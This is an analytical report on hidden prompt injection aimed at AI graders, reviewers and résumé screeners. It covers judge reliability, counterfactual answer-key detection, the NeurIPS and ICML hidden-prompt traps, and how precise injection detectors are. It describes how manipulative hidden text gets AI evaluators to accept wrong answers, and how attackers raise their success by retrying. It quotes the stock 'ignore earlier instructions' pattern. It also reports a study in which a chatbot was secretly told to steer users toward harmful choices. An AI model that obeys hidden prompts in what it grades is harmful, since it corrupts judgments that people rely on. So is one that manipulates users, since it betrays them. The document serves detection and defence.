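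Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, measured this by having GPT-4.1 choose the better of two answers to each of 500 prompts, then repeating the test. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. Both runs used temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. Li, Xiong and colleagues also used that setting, which strengthens the suspicion that some of the small effects in their study were noise.

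The changes were concentrated among close calls. When the judge had rated the two answers equal, the outcome changed on a rerun 43% of the time, compared with about 5% when it had a strong preference. This is awkward for institutions because a hidden prompt that shifts the judgment slightly would also matter most for borderline submissions.

The solution is to run both versions several times and compare the averages. Suppose that a grader's marks for the same essay vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ. If the institution grades each version *k* times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

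σ × √(2/*k*)

and a difference of less than about twice this could easily be chance. With σ = 3 marks out of 100, one run of each version can reveal only a rise of more than about 8 marks. Ten runs of each, the number in the Wharton study, bring this down to about 3 marks. To detect a rise of a single mark, the institution would need about 72 runs of each version, which is affordable for one disputed essay but not for thousands.

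Many pairs together can show an effect that a single pair can't. The smallest rise that Karjus and colleagues saw, 2 points, might be chance in one essay. But all 100 of their essays scored higher, and if the changes were due to chance, some would have scored lower.

A clearer marking scheme also reduces the number of runs needed. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes an exam that a model graded with 28 yes-or-no criteria. Over four runs, 412 of the 435 candidates (94.7%) got the same pass-or-fail result every time.

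Comparing an evaluator's scores with and without the hidden text measures the text's effect, but not whether the clean score is right. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay scoring, found that models gave consistent but wrong scores, each model erring in its own direction. A constant bias mostly cancels out in the comparison, but it remains in the grade however many runs the institution averages. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) showed AI markers examples, which brought their average mark for physics essays close to that of human markers. The AI markers' ranking of the essays still had almost nothing to do with the human ranking. An evaluator could therefore resist every hidden prompt and still give grades that don't deserve trust.

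### Changing the answer key instead

An institution can only remove hidden text that it has found. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that does not require finding the text. The model judges the same unaltered submission twice, once against the correct answer key and once against a deliberately false one. For a question about a singer's backing group, the false key might be "Penguin".

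| With the correct key | With the false key | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Rejected | Correct answer |
| Accepted | Accepted | Attack |
| Rejected | Either | Wrong answer |

An honest, correct answer matches the first key but not the second. If the model accepts an answer under both keys, something other than the key must have led it to accept the answer. Liu and colleagues call this kind of manipulation a blind attack because the attacker doesn't need to know the right answer.

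The test of the method used 600 questions, each with a correct answer, a wrong answer and a manipulative response that did not answer the question. Using only the correct key, OpenAI's o1 accepted 599 of the 600 manipulative responses and GPT-4o accepted 575. With the false key added, the method caught 598 of them with o1 and 571 with GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, it also mistook 19 of the 600 correct answers for attacks, but with o1 it mistook none.

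Weaker models did much worse, partly because they couldn't reliably treat the false key as true. With GPT-3.5-turbo the method caught only 243 manipulative responses, and with Llama 3.1 8B it labelled 375 of the 600 correct answers as attacks.

If the evaluator resists an attempt, it rejects the answer at the first step, and the method records an ordinary wrong answer, as the last row of the decision table shows. This happened to 230 of the manipulative responses with GPT-3.5-turbo. The method therefore finds only the attempts that work. An evaluator that resisted every attempt would produce no true alarms, however many people were trying to manipulate it. So the number of alarms is a rough estimate of compromised verdicts, but not of attempts.

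The method also needs a correct answer to replace, and research papers, essays and job applications don't have one. An employer could perhaps score a résumé against an unrelated job and see whether it still ranked first, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. Even where a correct answer exists, the method looks for responses that the model still accepts after the replacement, so it could miss an attempt that gained only a mark or two.

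### When trust should fall and when it should rise

A resisted attempt can make an institution more confident in its evaluator and still leave it with more to worry about. Imagine a university that thinks its grader is equally likely to be strong, in which case 1% of manipulation attempts succeed, or weak, in which case 50% do. It also assumes that 0.1% of its 10,000 submissions contain an attempt. The average of the two success rates is 25.5%, so it expects about 2.5 compromised grades.

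Then the university finds one failed attempt. A strong grader resists 99% of attempts and a weak one 50%, so the probability that the grader is strong rises from 50% to 66%, and the expected success rate of attempts falls to about 17%. But the discovery may also persuade the university that attempts are more common than it thought. If it raises its estimate of the attempt rate to 0.5%, it should now expect about 9 compromised grades, and so trust the grades less even though it trusts the grader more.

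Even the improvement depends on how the university found the attempt. The calculation assumes that the university would have been just as likely to notice a successful attempt. If it could only have noticed a failed attempt, finding one is not evidence about the grader, and the probability should stay at 50%.

A resisted attempt may justify lower trust because it shows that somebody considers the evaluator worth attacking, and trying again may take almost no effort. If every try has the same independent chance *s* of working, the chance that at least one of *k* tries works is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. If *s* is 1%, that chance is about 10% after ten tries and 47% after 64.

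Real attackers can do better or worse than the formula predicts. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, it predicts that 64 tries against GPT-5.5 would succeed in about 27% of tasks, but they succeeded in 65%, presumably because the attacking program learned from its failures. Against Sonnet 5, the formula predicts 73% and the actual figure was 31%, so there must have been some tasks where the program would fail however often it tried. Success was much more common when the attacker only needed to change the model's answer (81% for GPT-5.5 and 41% for Sonnet 5) than when it needed the model to take some action (29% and 8%). A grade is an answer, so success rates against AI graders may be closer to the higher figures.

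This argument is strongest where people can try repeatedly and see the result each time, as on a practice-essay site that returns a score within seconds. It is weaker for a conference. Authors with access to the same model may still be able to practise privately, though, and the organisers would then see only the final version.

Higher trust makes sense when the failed attempt was part of a proper test. In such a test, the institution plants the attempts itself or finds them in a way that doesn't favour failures, uses many different texts, and compares scores with and without them. A few hundred failures under those conditions are good evidence that the evaluator resists attempts of that kind. A single hidden prompt that a member of staff happens to notice meets none of these conditions, and if it copies a template the institution has already tested, the institution has little reason to change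 its opinion of the evaluator.

A passed test also goes out of date. Li, Xiong and colleagues warn that companies may change the models they host, so that the same experiment gives slightly different results later. Yorke dealt with this by using a fixed version of GPT-4.1. An institution that can't do the same has to repeat its test whenever the model changes, and it may not know when that happens.

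## Does suspicion spread to people who did nothing?

In mid-2026 a reviewer for the NeurIPS conference rejected a paper because he had found a hidden prompt in it. The conference's organisers had put it there to catch reviewers who give their assigned papers to a chatbot. Nobody had tried to manipulate an evaluator, but the paper's authors were nearly penalised anyway. ICML had set a similar trap a few months earlier and took great care to accuse only the guilty reviewers, but it also ended up hurting people who had done nothing, in a different way.

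### The wrong suspects at NeurIPS

NeurIPS lets its reviewers use chatbots for background research but forbids them to upload the papers they review, which are confidential. The Transmitter reported that the organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent out to enforce the ban. A language model that reads such a paper should include certain phrases in its review, which the organisers can then search for.

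Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, had eight papers to review. He sometimes converts PDFs into Word documents, which makes some hidden text visible. He found a hidden prompt in the first paper, assumed its authors had written it, and rejected the paper. Then he found prompts in a second paper, saw researchers discussing the matter on Reddit, and withdrew his objection.

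His first conclusion, that an author had hidden the prompt, was sensible. In its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) strictly prohibits prompt injection by authors, but after the discoveries of July 2025 a reviewer had good reason to think that some authors did it anyway. Finding a prompt in a second paper made that explanation look doubtful. If authors hide prompts in 1% of papers, a reviewer with eight papers has about an 8% chance of getting at least one with a prompt, but only about a 0.3% chance of getting two or more. After the second discovery, it was much more likely that one party had put prompts in all the papers. A reviewer who converted only one file would not have had this evidence.

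Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the version of her own paper that the organisers had prepared for reviewers. A NeurIPS author's paper could therefore seem to break the conference's rules even though the author had done nothing.

When reviewers contacted the organisers about the prompts, the organisers told them not to penalise the papers. A reviewer who marks a paper down without contacting them never gets that reply, and the authors never learn why their score is low. Auer thinks other papers may have been rejected in this way. Searches in early December 2026 found no report from NeurIPS on how many reviewers the prompts caught or how many authors were blamed for them.

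Better AI evaluators could make this kind of mistake more common. If they reported hidden text reliably, many more reviewers would learn that a paper contains a prompt. Most would probably blame the authors, as Auer did, even though a report that hidden text exists doesn't show who wrote it.

The organisers could have avoided the problem by telling all reviewers about the prompts in advance. They told The Transmitter that they couldn't discuss the prompts in detail without making them less effective. This is surely true to some extent, but ICML's method was public for almost the entire review period and still caught hundreds of people, which suggests that the loss is smaller than one might fear.

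### How ICML caught 506 reviewers

ICML received 24,661 submissions in 2026 and had 17,886 reviewers. It had banned language models outright the year before, but this time it offered two policies. Policy A, the conservative one, prohibited reviewers from using a language model, except inadvertently through tools such as search engines and grammar checkers. Policy B, the permissive one, let reviewers use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

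Authors could insist on Policy A, and did so for 29% of main-track papers. Among the reviewers who stated a preference, 16% wanted Policy A, 34% wanted Policy B and half would accept either. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the conference's official account (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A. The reviewers the conference caught had therefore agreed not to use a model.

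The method came from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), whose authors include Nihar Shah, the conference's scientific integrity chair. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then hid an instruction in the PDF for any model reading it to use both phrases in the review. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most of the leading models complied more than 80% of the time. They follow this kind of instruction far more often than hidden prompts for a better score, perhaps because including a harmless phrase doesn't conflict with the task.

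An honest reviewer could write both phrases only by coincidence. ICML put the probability of even one such coincidence across all the reviews under Policy A (the family-wise error rate) at 1 in 10,000. There were about 53,000 of these reviews, so the probability for a single review is roughly 1 in 500 million. In an earlier test on real reviews from ICLR 2021 and ICLR 2024 that contained no planted phrases, the method flagged none when the family-wise error rate was controlled.

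Most detectors can't offer a guarantee like this, including the detector of AI-written text that NeurIPS ran on its position papers. ICML could because it chose its phrases at random, which let it calculate the chance of a coincidental match without knowing which reviews were innocent. A person also checked every review ICML flagged, because a reviewer who noticed the hidden instruction and mentioned it would have been flagged too.

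The search flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. ICML deleted all 795. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool, together with all their reviews, because more than half of their reviews had been flagged. Of the 506, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, meaning authors who had to review other people's papers because they had submitted their own. ICML desk-rejected the submissions they were responsible for, 497 papers in all, or about 2% of everything it had received. (The first version of the announcement attributed these papers to all 506 reviewers. ICML corrected this on 26 March.)

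So it is very unlikely that ICML accused even one reviewer by coincidence. But Agarwal and colleagues write that a flag shows only that the reviewer used a language model at some point in composing the review. They pass no judgment on the review's quality or the reviewer's intentions.

### The co-authors

ICML accurately identified reviewers who had broken the rules, but it penalized them by rejecting papers, and most papers have several authors. The conference had 76,159 authors for its 24,661 submissions, or about three per paper. If the 497 rejected papers were typical, they listed at least 1,500 names, of which roughly 500 were the offending reviewers and about 1,000 were co-authors. This is a rough estimate, and some people may be counted more than once, but the penalty probably affected more people who had kept the rules than people who had broken them.

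The co-authors could hardly have prevented it. ICML had warned that reviewers who violated its policy could have their own submissions rejected. But under its rules, only the reviewer could see which policy applied to him or her, so co-authors couldn't look up whether a colleague had promised to avoid language models. They also couldn't read the colleague's reviews, which are confidential.

There is still a case for the penalty. A conference that requires each submission to supply a reviewer can argue that a paper hasn't met this requirement if its reviewer hands the job to a machine. A penalty that spares the reviewer's own papers might also deter very few people. NeurIPS applies similar pressure to reviewers who are late or grossly negligent. Their co-authors can temporarily lose access to the reviews of their joint papers, and in the worst cases the papers can face desk rejection. But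 NeurIPS tells co-authors which of them are also reviewers so that they can remind a colleague of a deadline, and they can't monitor a colleague's use of a chatbot in the same way.

ICML penalized these co-authors because they were on the paper, not because it distrusted them, so strictly speaking this is not suspicion spillover. Suspicion may still follow. A department head or future collaborator who hears that ICML rejected a paper for breaking its rules on language models won't necessarily know which author was responsible, even though the conference's flags accurately identified who had used a model.

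Deleting reviews also hurt the authors whose papers the 506 had reviewed. Main-track papers averaged just under four reviews each, so losing one removed a sizeable part of a paper's feedback. The area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of individual papers, might then have to find a replacement. Agarwal and colleagues also warned that some reviewers might stop responding after losing their own submissions.

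### The reviewers nobody caught

The hidden prompts mainly caught careless reviewers who gave the PDF to a model and copied its output into the review. A reviewer who rewrote the text or removed the instruction would not have been caught. After the conference's review process ended, Kim, Deng and colleagues (*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026) ran an anonymous survey of 1,486 reviewers and area chairs. They also ran the AI-text detector Pangram on a sample of the reviews.

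| | Policy A (no use) | Policy B (limited use) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, approximately | 53,000 | 34,000 |
| Share that contained both planted phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Penalty for those reviews | Deletion, and desk rejection of reciprocal reviewers' papers | None |
| Surveyed reviewers who admitted a prohibited use | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram classed as human-written* | 48% | 35% |

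\* Among reviewers whom ICML had assigned to a policy at random.

The survey left out the people ICML had already caught, so the 22.5% counts only rule-breakers it missed. If the survey is representative, about 2,400 of the roughly 11,300 reviewers under Policy A broke the rule without being caught, compared with 506 who were caught. ICML would then have caught about one offender in six. Respondents were volunteers, and reviewers with the conference's top award were overrepresented, although correcting for the awards barely changed the result (23.3%). The Pangram figures suggest even wider use, but detectors often classify human writing as machine-written when a model has only polished it.

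Suspicion also falls on honest reviewers, because authors can't tell which reviewers broke the rule. If a paper had four reviewers, all under Policy A, and each acted independently, there was about a 64% chance (1 − 0.775^4) that at least one of them used a model. Any single reviewer was still more than three times as likely to have kept the promise as to have broken it, but all four look equally doubtful to the author. Some of that suspicion is warranted, given how many reviewers broke the rule.

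ICML's data give little support to the suspicion that machine-assisted reviews led to papers being rejected. Of the papers whose authors had allowed Policy B, the organisers moved a random 10% to Policy A. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers it moved and 26.5% of the rest, and their average scores were almost identical (3.31 and 3.32 out of 6). The experiment compared policies rather than actual use, so widespread rule-breaking under Policy A would have hidden part of any difference. It couldn't have hidden all of it, because the Pangram results show that the policy changed how reviewers worked.

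### Shah, Auer and Atito

Shah, who led the ICML effort and shared the method with NeurIPS, told The Transmitter that hidden prompts are "viable and feasible" and that researchers overwhelmingly supported them. He said he had hardly seen such support for anything in several years of working on peer review, and that people were tired of reviewers who pasted in machine-written reviews without any effort of their own.

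Auer objects that a trap presumes bad faith and damages the relationship reviewing depends on. He wrote that a conference doesn't build a healthy culture by "treating your reviewers as suspects", and he would rather discuss how reviewers should use AI than prohibit it. Atito thinks hidden prompts may filter out some problems but don't address peer review's larger ones, and that reviewers get too much of the blame because they are "the visible point of failure".

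The survey gives some support to Atito's point. Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline use often mentioned workload and time pressure, and others were unsure what was allowed. ICML's submissions had nearly quadrupled in three years, and a trap doesn't reduce that workload or clarify the rules.

The disagreement between Shah and Auer is harder to settle because both are defending trust. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that trust in each other is what their field most needs to protect. For ICML, that seems to mean an author's confidence that reviewers who promise not to use a model will keep their promise. Auer means a reviewer's confidence that the conference regards him as honest. A hidden prompt could raise the author's confidence and lower the reviewer's. Shah relies on the reaction he received, and Auer on his own experience as a reviewer. Kim and colleagues asked which uses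 of language models people would allow, but didn't report measuring whether the hidden prompts had changed anyone's trust. Several of their respondents praised the method but called it "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models can get around it. Others said that unenforceable bans mainly punish honest people.

Both sides might accept that consent is an important difference between the two conferences. ICML's reviewers could choose a policy that allowed some use of language models, and those caught under Policy A had explicitly agreed not to use them, so it is hard to call that entrapment. But the reviewers' consent did not help the authors at NeurIPS whose papers carried a prompt they hadn't written, or the co-authors at ICML.

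Reviewers who check papers for prompt injections may also come to suspect innocent authors. A few of the reviewers Kim and colleagues surveyed had used language models to run such checks. If a conference has planted its own prompts in the submissions, a careful check will find one every time, and the reviewer may blame the paper's authors for it.

### How much suspicion is reasonable?

Suspicion of people who did nothing can be reasonable. Discovering one manipulation attempt can raise an institution's estimate of how common attempts are, which should make it slightly more suspicious of every submission it hasn't examined.

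Suppose an employer believes the share of applications with a hidden prompt is either 0.1% or 1%, and considers both equally likely. It checks 100 applications thoroughly and finds exactly one hidden prompt. This result has a probability of about 9% if the true share is 0.1% and about 37% if it is 1%, so the employer should now be about 80% sure of the higher figure. Its estimate of the chance that any unchecked application has a hidden prompt rises from 0.55% to 0.82%.

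That 50% increase may well justify scanning the remaining applications, but it doesn't justify marking any of them down, because each applicant is still more than 99% likely to be innocent. Someone who becomes noticeably wary of the next applicant has overreacted, even though a little more suspicion was warranted.

More suspicion is reasonable when submissions have something in common. If two applications contain the same unusual text or come through the same agency, finding an attempted manipulation in one is stronger evidence about the other. But a shared feature can also clear people. At NeurIPS, the same prompt appeared in unrelated papers, which was the best sign that their authors had not written it.

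### Retractions, advertisements and news

Outside peer review, people do seem to distrust more than just the guilty, and researchers have measured this in several settings. The longest-lasting effect they found was in science. *Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 1,100 retracted papers. It compared citations to closely related papers, published before the retraction, with citations to similar papers elsewhere. The related papers lost 5–10% of their citations, and the loss persisted.

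Part of this could be healthy caution, since researchers ought to avoid work built on a retracted result. But Azoulay and colleagues found two signs that academics were also avoiding guilt by association. The loss was much larger when the retraction involved fraud or misconduct than when it followed an honest mistake. And researchers in companies, who have just as much reason to avoid unsound results but less academic standing to protect, reacted much less than academics did.

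In *The Defensive Consumer* (2007), Darke and Ritchie showed people a deceptive advertisement, followed by others. After discovering the deception, people responded less favourably to the later advertisements, including those from unrelated companies. Darke and Ritchie explain this as a kind of stereotyping, in which one deceptive advertiser makes people think worse of advertising in general.

Both studies are about deception that worked, at least for a while. The retracted papers had passed peer review and other scientists had read them as sound, and the consumers had believed the first advertisement. A resisted attempt fools nobody, so the reaction would probably be milder. But the person who discovers it learns the same thing about the culprit's intentions, and the larger penalty for fraud suggests that intentions matter a good deal.

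Studies of misinformation more closely match the situation of an institution that finds a manipulation attempt and has to decide what to announce. Clayton and colleagues, in *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2020), showed people true and false news headlines. Some saw a general warning about misleading information on social media, while others saw labels on particular false headlines. The general warning lowered belief in both false and true headlines. The labels lowered belief in the headlines they were attached to and had no measurable effect on belief in unlabeled headlines, true or false.

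If this carries over, an institution does less harm by dealing with the particular submission than by warning all its assessors about manipulative applications. The effects in this experiment were modest, though, and specific corrections can have side effects too. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, in which fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation also made accurate information less credible.

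### Trust in AI after meeting a manipulative chatbot

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that measured whether distrust spreads from one AI system to others. The researchers had 488 people in the United States ask a chatbot for advice on a subject they felt unsure about. They had secretly instructed the chatbot to steer each person towards something harmful, such as risky decisions about money. About half of the participants used a plain chat window. The rest used an interface that, after the chatbot's third reply, warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative and began to label its tactics.

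The warnings greatly reduced the chatbot's influence. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who weren't warned moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for people who were. The warned group also thought much worse of the chatbot, rating its good intentions at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the other group.

Everyone rated four statements about AI assistants in general, also out of 7, before the conversation and again after the researchers revealed the chatbot's hidden aim.

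| AI assistants in general... | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| give useful, competent advice | 5.26 → 5.04 | 5.22 → 4.84 |
| have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 | 4.61 → 4.18 |
| are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |
| give advice I would act on without checking | 3.29 → 2.99 | 3.47 → 3.07 |

Every rating fell, and every fall was statistically significant except the 0.06-point fall for best interests without warnings. The falls averaged about a quarter of a point without warnings and a little under half a point with them, which is small compared with the damage to trust in the chatbot itself. Still, after meeting only one bad chatbot, which researchers had built to be bad, participants trusted the others less.

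The right-hand column is the most relevant to failed attempts, because the manipulation mostly failed in that group. The group's trust in AI still fell at least as much as in the group where the manipulation had worked, and it fell significantly more on the question of users' best interests. People who resisted the chatbot's influence still held its behaviour against other AI systems. If anything, seeing the manipulation pointed out as it happened made them more suspicious.

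The experiment can't show what caused the fall. It had no group that talked to an honest chatbot, and both groups gave their second ratings after the researchers had told them about the deception. Learning about the hidden aim may have contributed as much to the fall as talking to the chatbot, and some people may have changed their ratings just because they were answering the question a second time. Smith and colleagues also didn't follow participants beyond the session, so the effect could have faded within days.

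It also matters who is manipulating whom. In this experiment an AI tried to manipulate people, whereas a hidden prompt is a person's attempt to manipulate an AI. Someone who hears that a rival put a prompt in a job application learns something about the rival, and perhaps that the employer's software is a target, but not that the software is dishonest. Distrust might then spread to other applicants more than to other AI systems, though none of these experiments tested that. The closest thing to a direct observation is still Auer's first paper, where he suspected authors who had hidden nothing and stopped only because he happened to open a second file.

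## How many innocent submissions does detection flag?

Auer blamed the wrong people after finding one hidden prompt by accident. An employer or conference that scans every submission with software can make the same mistake hundreds of times in an afternoon. How often this happens depends on the detector and on how rare real attempts are. In the largest study of real job applications, the main detector was wrong about roughly one in seven of the résumés it flagged. An off-the-shelf detector flagged nearly all of the subset of those résumés it was tested on.

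### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

The 1% figure for résumés comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The recruitment platform hireEZ supplied 196,682 résumés without names or contact details, and the study's main detector flagged 2,030 of them.

Few of the flagged résumés contained anything like the hidden prompts in research papers. In 90.5% of the flagged résumés from one collection and 95.7% from the other, the hidden text was only keywords or other professional content, such as a list of skills. That leaves about 140 résumés with a hidden instruction, or one in 1,400 of all the résumés. Hidden keywords are also older than AI evaluators. Zhang and colleagues found them in résumés from 2019, when applicants were presumably trying to fool simple keyword-matching software. Hidden keywords are still manipulation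 attempts, but experiments on whether models obey hidden orders don't measure how keywords affect a score. The researchers couldn't measure their effect either, because they had no data on who got an interview.

The share of résumés with hidden text seems to have been falling. Duke University's account of the study described a sevenfold rise between July 2024 and November 2025, but this was presumably a rise in the number of these résumés, which grew because the number of applications grew. The study's figures show that the share fell over that period from around 1.5% to 1.0% in one collection. In the other, it fell from about 1.2% in 2024 to 0.67% in late 2025. An employer who assumes a base rate of 1% today may be overestimating.

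### One flag in seven

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors, both using OpenAI's GPT-5. The main detector searches a file for text that a reader couldn't see and passes only that text to the model, which decides whether somebody hid it to influence the screening. The comparison detector gives the model pictures of the pages and all the text extracted from the file, and the model checks for text that is missing from the pictures.

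The researchers ran both detectors on 62,029 résumés and checked samples of the results by hand.

| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Real attempts among those checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Main detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Comparison detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The main detector flagged 793 résumés in total (517 + 276). If 60% of the 276 were real attempts, as in the sample, then about 683 of the flagged résumés were real attempts and about 110 were innocent, which gives a precision of 86.1%. The comparison detector flagged fewer résumés and had a precision of 92.7%, so about one in 14 of its flags was wrong.

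The main detector flagged about 0.18% of innocent résumés, or one in 550, so an honest applicant is very unlikely to be flagged. But one in seven of the flagged résumés a recruiter sees is innocent. If the same precision held for the whole study, about 280 of the 2,030 flagged résumés contained no manipulation attempt.

Most of the main detector's false alarms came from design elements and leftovers from templates. Common examples were decorative text in the same colour as the background, fragments of watermarks left by file converters, and oddly formatted headers and footers. An applicant may never have seen the text that caused the flag. The comparison detector's model sometimes labelled visible text as hidden, especially when it had to compare a lot of text with the pictures.

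The true error rates could be higher. About a quarter of the résumés in the collection are missing from this comparison, mainly because the comparison detector ran out of time on very long ones with tables or several columns, and these could easily have a different rate of false alarms. The people checking flags by hand counted a flag as correct if the text was there, was hard to see, and looked like a deliberate attempt to influence the screening. They worked from anonymous files and didn't contact any applicants, so if a résumé-writing service had hidden keywords without telling its customer, they would have correctly counted a real attempt even though the applicant was innocent.

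### Acting only when both detectors agree

All 100 of the hand-checked résumés that both detectors had flagged contained real attempts. By the rule of three, the employer can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such flags are false, which would be at most about 15 of the 517. But it would miss attempts that only one detector found. The hand checks imply these totals for the 62,029 résumés:

| The employer acts on flags from | Résumés flagged | Innocent résumés flagged | Share of known attempts caught |
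|---|---|---|---|
| Either detector | 878 | about 154 | 100% |
| The main detector | 793 | about 110 | 94% |
| The comparison detector | 602 | 44 | 77% |
| Both detectors | 517 | none found in 100 | 71% |

An employer that switches from the main detector to requiring agreement flags about 110 fewer innocent applicants and misses about 166 more attempts. The switch seems worthwhile if a flag means rejection, since a missed list of keywords may not change the outcome. If a flag only means that a person looks at the file, either approach is acceptable.

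Requiring both detectors to agree doesn't have to cost much, because the employer only needs to run the comparison detector on résumés that the main detector has already flagged. The comparison detector costs about 134 times as much per résumé as the main detector, and running it on all 200,000 or so résumés would cost about $2,680. Running it on just the 2,030 flagged résumés in the study would cost about $27.

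The last column counts only "known" attempts, meaning the estimated 724 that at least one detector found. Nobody knows how many both missed. The researchers found none among 100 résumés that neither detector had flagged, but such a small sample from 61,151 is statistically compatible with a rate of up to 3%, or about 1,800 missed attempts. The two detectors together may therefore have found anywhere from less than a third of all attempts to nearly all of them.

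The overlap between the detectors suggests that few attempts escaped both. The main detector found 517 of the 558 attempts that the comparison detector found, or 93%. If it also found 93% of all attempts, there were about 737 in total, and only 13 escaped both detectors. This calculation assumes that the detectors miss attempts independently. But both use the same model to look for hidden text, so an attempt that escapes one is probably more likely to escape the other.

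Zhang and colleagues' 1% figure includes false alarms, and without them it would be about 0.9%. They call the 1% a conservative lower bound because they may have missed some attempts, but it is a lower bound only if the detector missed at least as many attempts as it wrongly reported.

### Why rare attempts make weak flags

A detector's precision depends on its recall, its false positive rate and the base rate:

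precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When manipulation attempts are rare, most flagged submissions are innocent if the false positive rate is higher than the recall times the base rate. For example, if 1% of submissions contain an attempt and the detector catches 90% of those, most of its flags are wrong if it flags more than about 0.9% of innocent submissions.

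The table below applies the formula to two detectors. The first is the main résumé detector, using its recall of known attempts. The second is from *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a September test of detectors that screen short prompts before a language model receives them. It is the most accurate of the three that Shire and Kim trained themselves. They calculated its precision at base rates of 10% and 0.1%, and the other figures follow from the same error rates.

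| Share of submissions with an attempt | Precision of the main résumé detector | Precision of Shire and Kim's detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 89% |
| 1% | 84% | 43% |
| 0.1% | 34% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 0.7% |

For résumés, the 1% row is about right. Research papers probably belong further down, since researchers have found few cases on arXiv. Suppose a conference receives 25,000 papers, 25 of which contain a hidden prompt, and checks them with a detector as good as the main résumé detector. The detector would flag about 24 of the 25, along with about 45 innocent papers.

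This also means that flags become less reliable as manipulation becomes rarer. In the résumé collection where the flagged share fell to 0.67%, a constant false positive rate of 0.18% would make more than a quarter of the late-2025 flags false, compared with one in seven in the hand-checked sample. Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants became more cautious as employers became more aware of the practice. If so, deterrence made each remaining flag weaker evidence against the applicant.

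### Off-the-shelf detectors on the same résumés

An employer is more likely to use an existing detector than to build one. Zhang and colleagues tested three general prompt-injection detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained a real attempt. The study reports each detector's recall and precision, which are enough to estimate how many innocent résumés it flagged.

| Detector | Attempts flagged, out of 100 | Innocent résumés flagged, out of 9,900 | Precision |
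|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 87 | about 9,600 | 0.9% |
| PromptArmor | 7 | 5 | 58.3% |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 6 | 45.5% |

DataSentinel had a recall of 87%, but if the 87 attempts it caught make up 0.9% of its flags, it flagged about 9,670 résumés, and all but 87 were innocent. Flagging every résumé would have done better, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 1%. DataSentinel flagged 97% of innocent résumés and 87% of manipulated ones, so a flag was very slight evidence that the applicant was honest. Its designers had trained it to keep false positives low, and it may well do so on the kinds of text they had in mind.

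PromptArmor and PromptGuard flagged hardly any innocent résumés, but they missed at least 93% of the attempts because they look for instructions, and most of the attempts contained none. A hidden list of skills looks exactly like a visible one in plain text, so a detector has to compare the text with the page as displayed to tell that a reader couldn't see it.

The comparison favored the researchers' own two detectors over the other three. It used 100 attempts that both of their detectors had flagged and 9,900 innocent résumés that neither had flagged, so their detectors would necessarily have scored perfectly. The results are still good evidence that employers should test a detector on their own documents before trusting it.

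### Why the word "ignore" sets off an alarm

General detectors often flag innocent text because of a single word. Developers usually train a detector on examples of attacks and harmless text, and training favours any feature that distinguishes the two. Attackers often tell a model to ignore its earlier instructions, and the word "ignore" is less common in the harmless examples. A detector can therefore do well in training by treating the word as a sign of an attack.

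Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built an early test of this problem, called NotInject. They found 113 words that were much more common in attacks than in harmless text, then had GPT-4o-mini write 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words. People checked the results. One sentence asks whether it is all right to ignore a warning in some code. All four of the freely available detectors they tested classified fewer than 60% of the sentences correctly, so each wrongly flagged more than 40%, compared with the 50% that random guessing would flag.

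To reduce false alarms, InjecGuard ran every token in a detector's vocabulary through it separately. No single token can be an attack, so any token that the detector flagged revealed a bias. InjecGuard then had a model write 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens and retrained the detector with these sentences included. The new detector, also called InjecGuard, classified 87% of the NotInject sentences correctly.

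A year later, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, put similar trigger words into harmless requests to assistants for six subjects, including shopping, travel and programming. PromptGuard flagged every request in four subjects. GPT-4o, a general model that the researchers asked to identify attacks, flagged between 3% and 13%, but it had also written the requests, which may have given it an advantage. The results for InjecGuard are hard to believe. In five subjects, it reportedly flagged at least 98% of the harmless requests and missed at least 98% of the attacks, which is the result that swapped labels would produce.

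Kholkar and Ahuja also trained their own detector. It flagged at most about 2% of the harmless requests in the three subjects they trained it for, but 21% of the harmless sentences in NotInject. It had apparently learned to recognize harmless text that resembled its new training examples, but was much worse at recognizing other harmless text.

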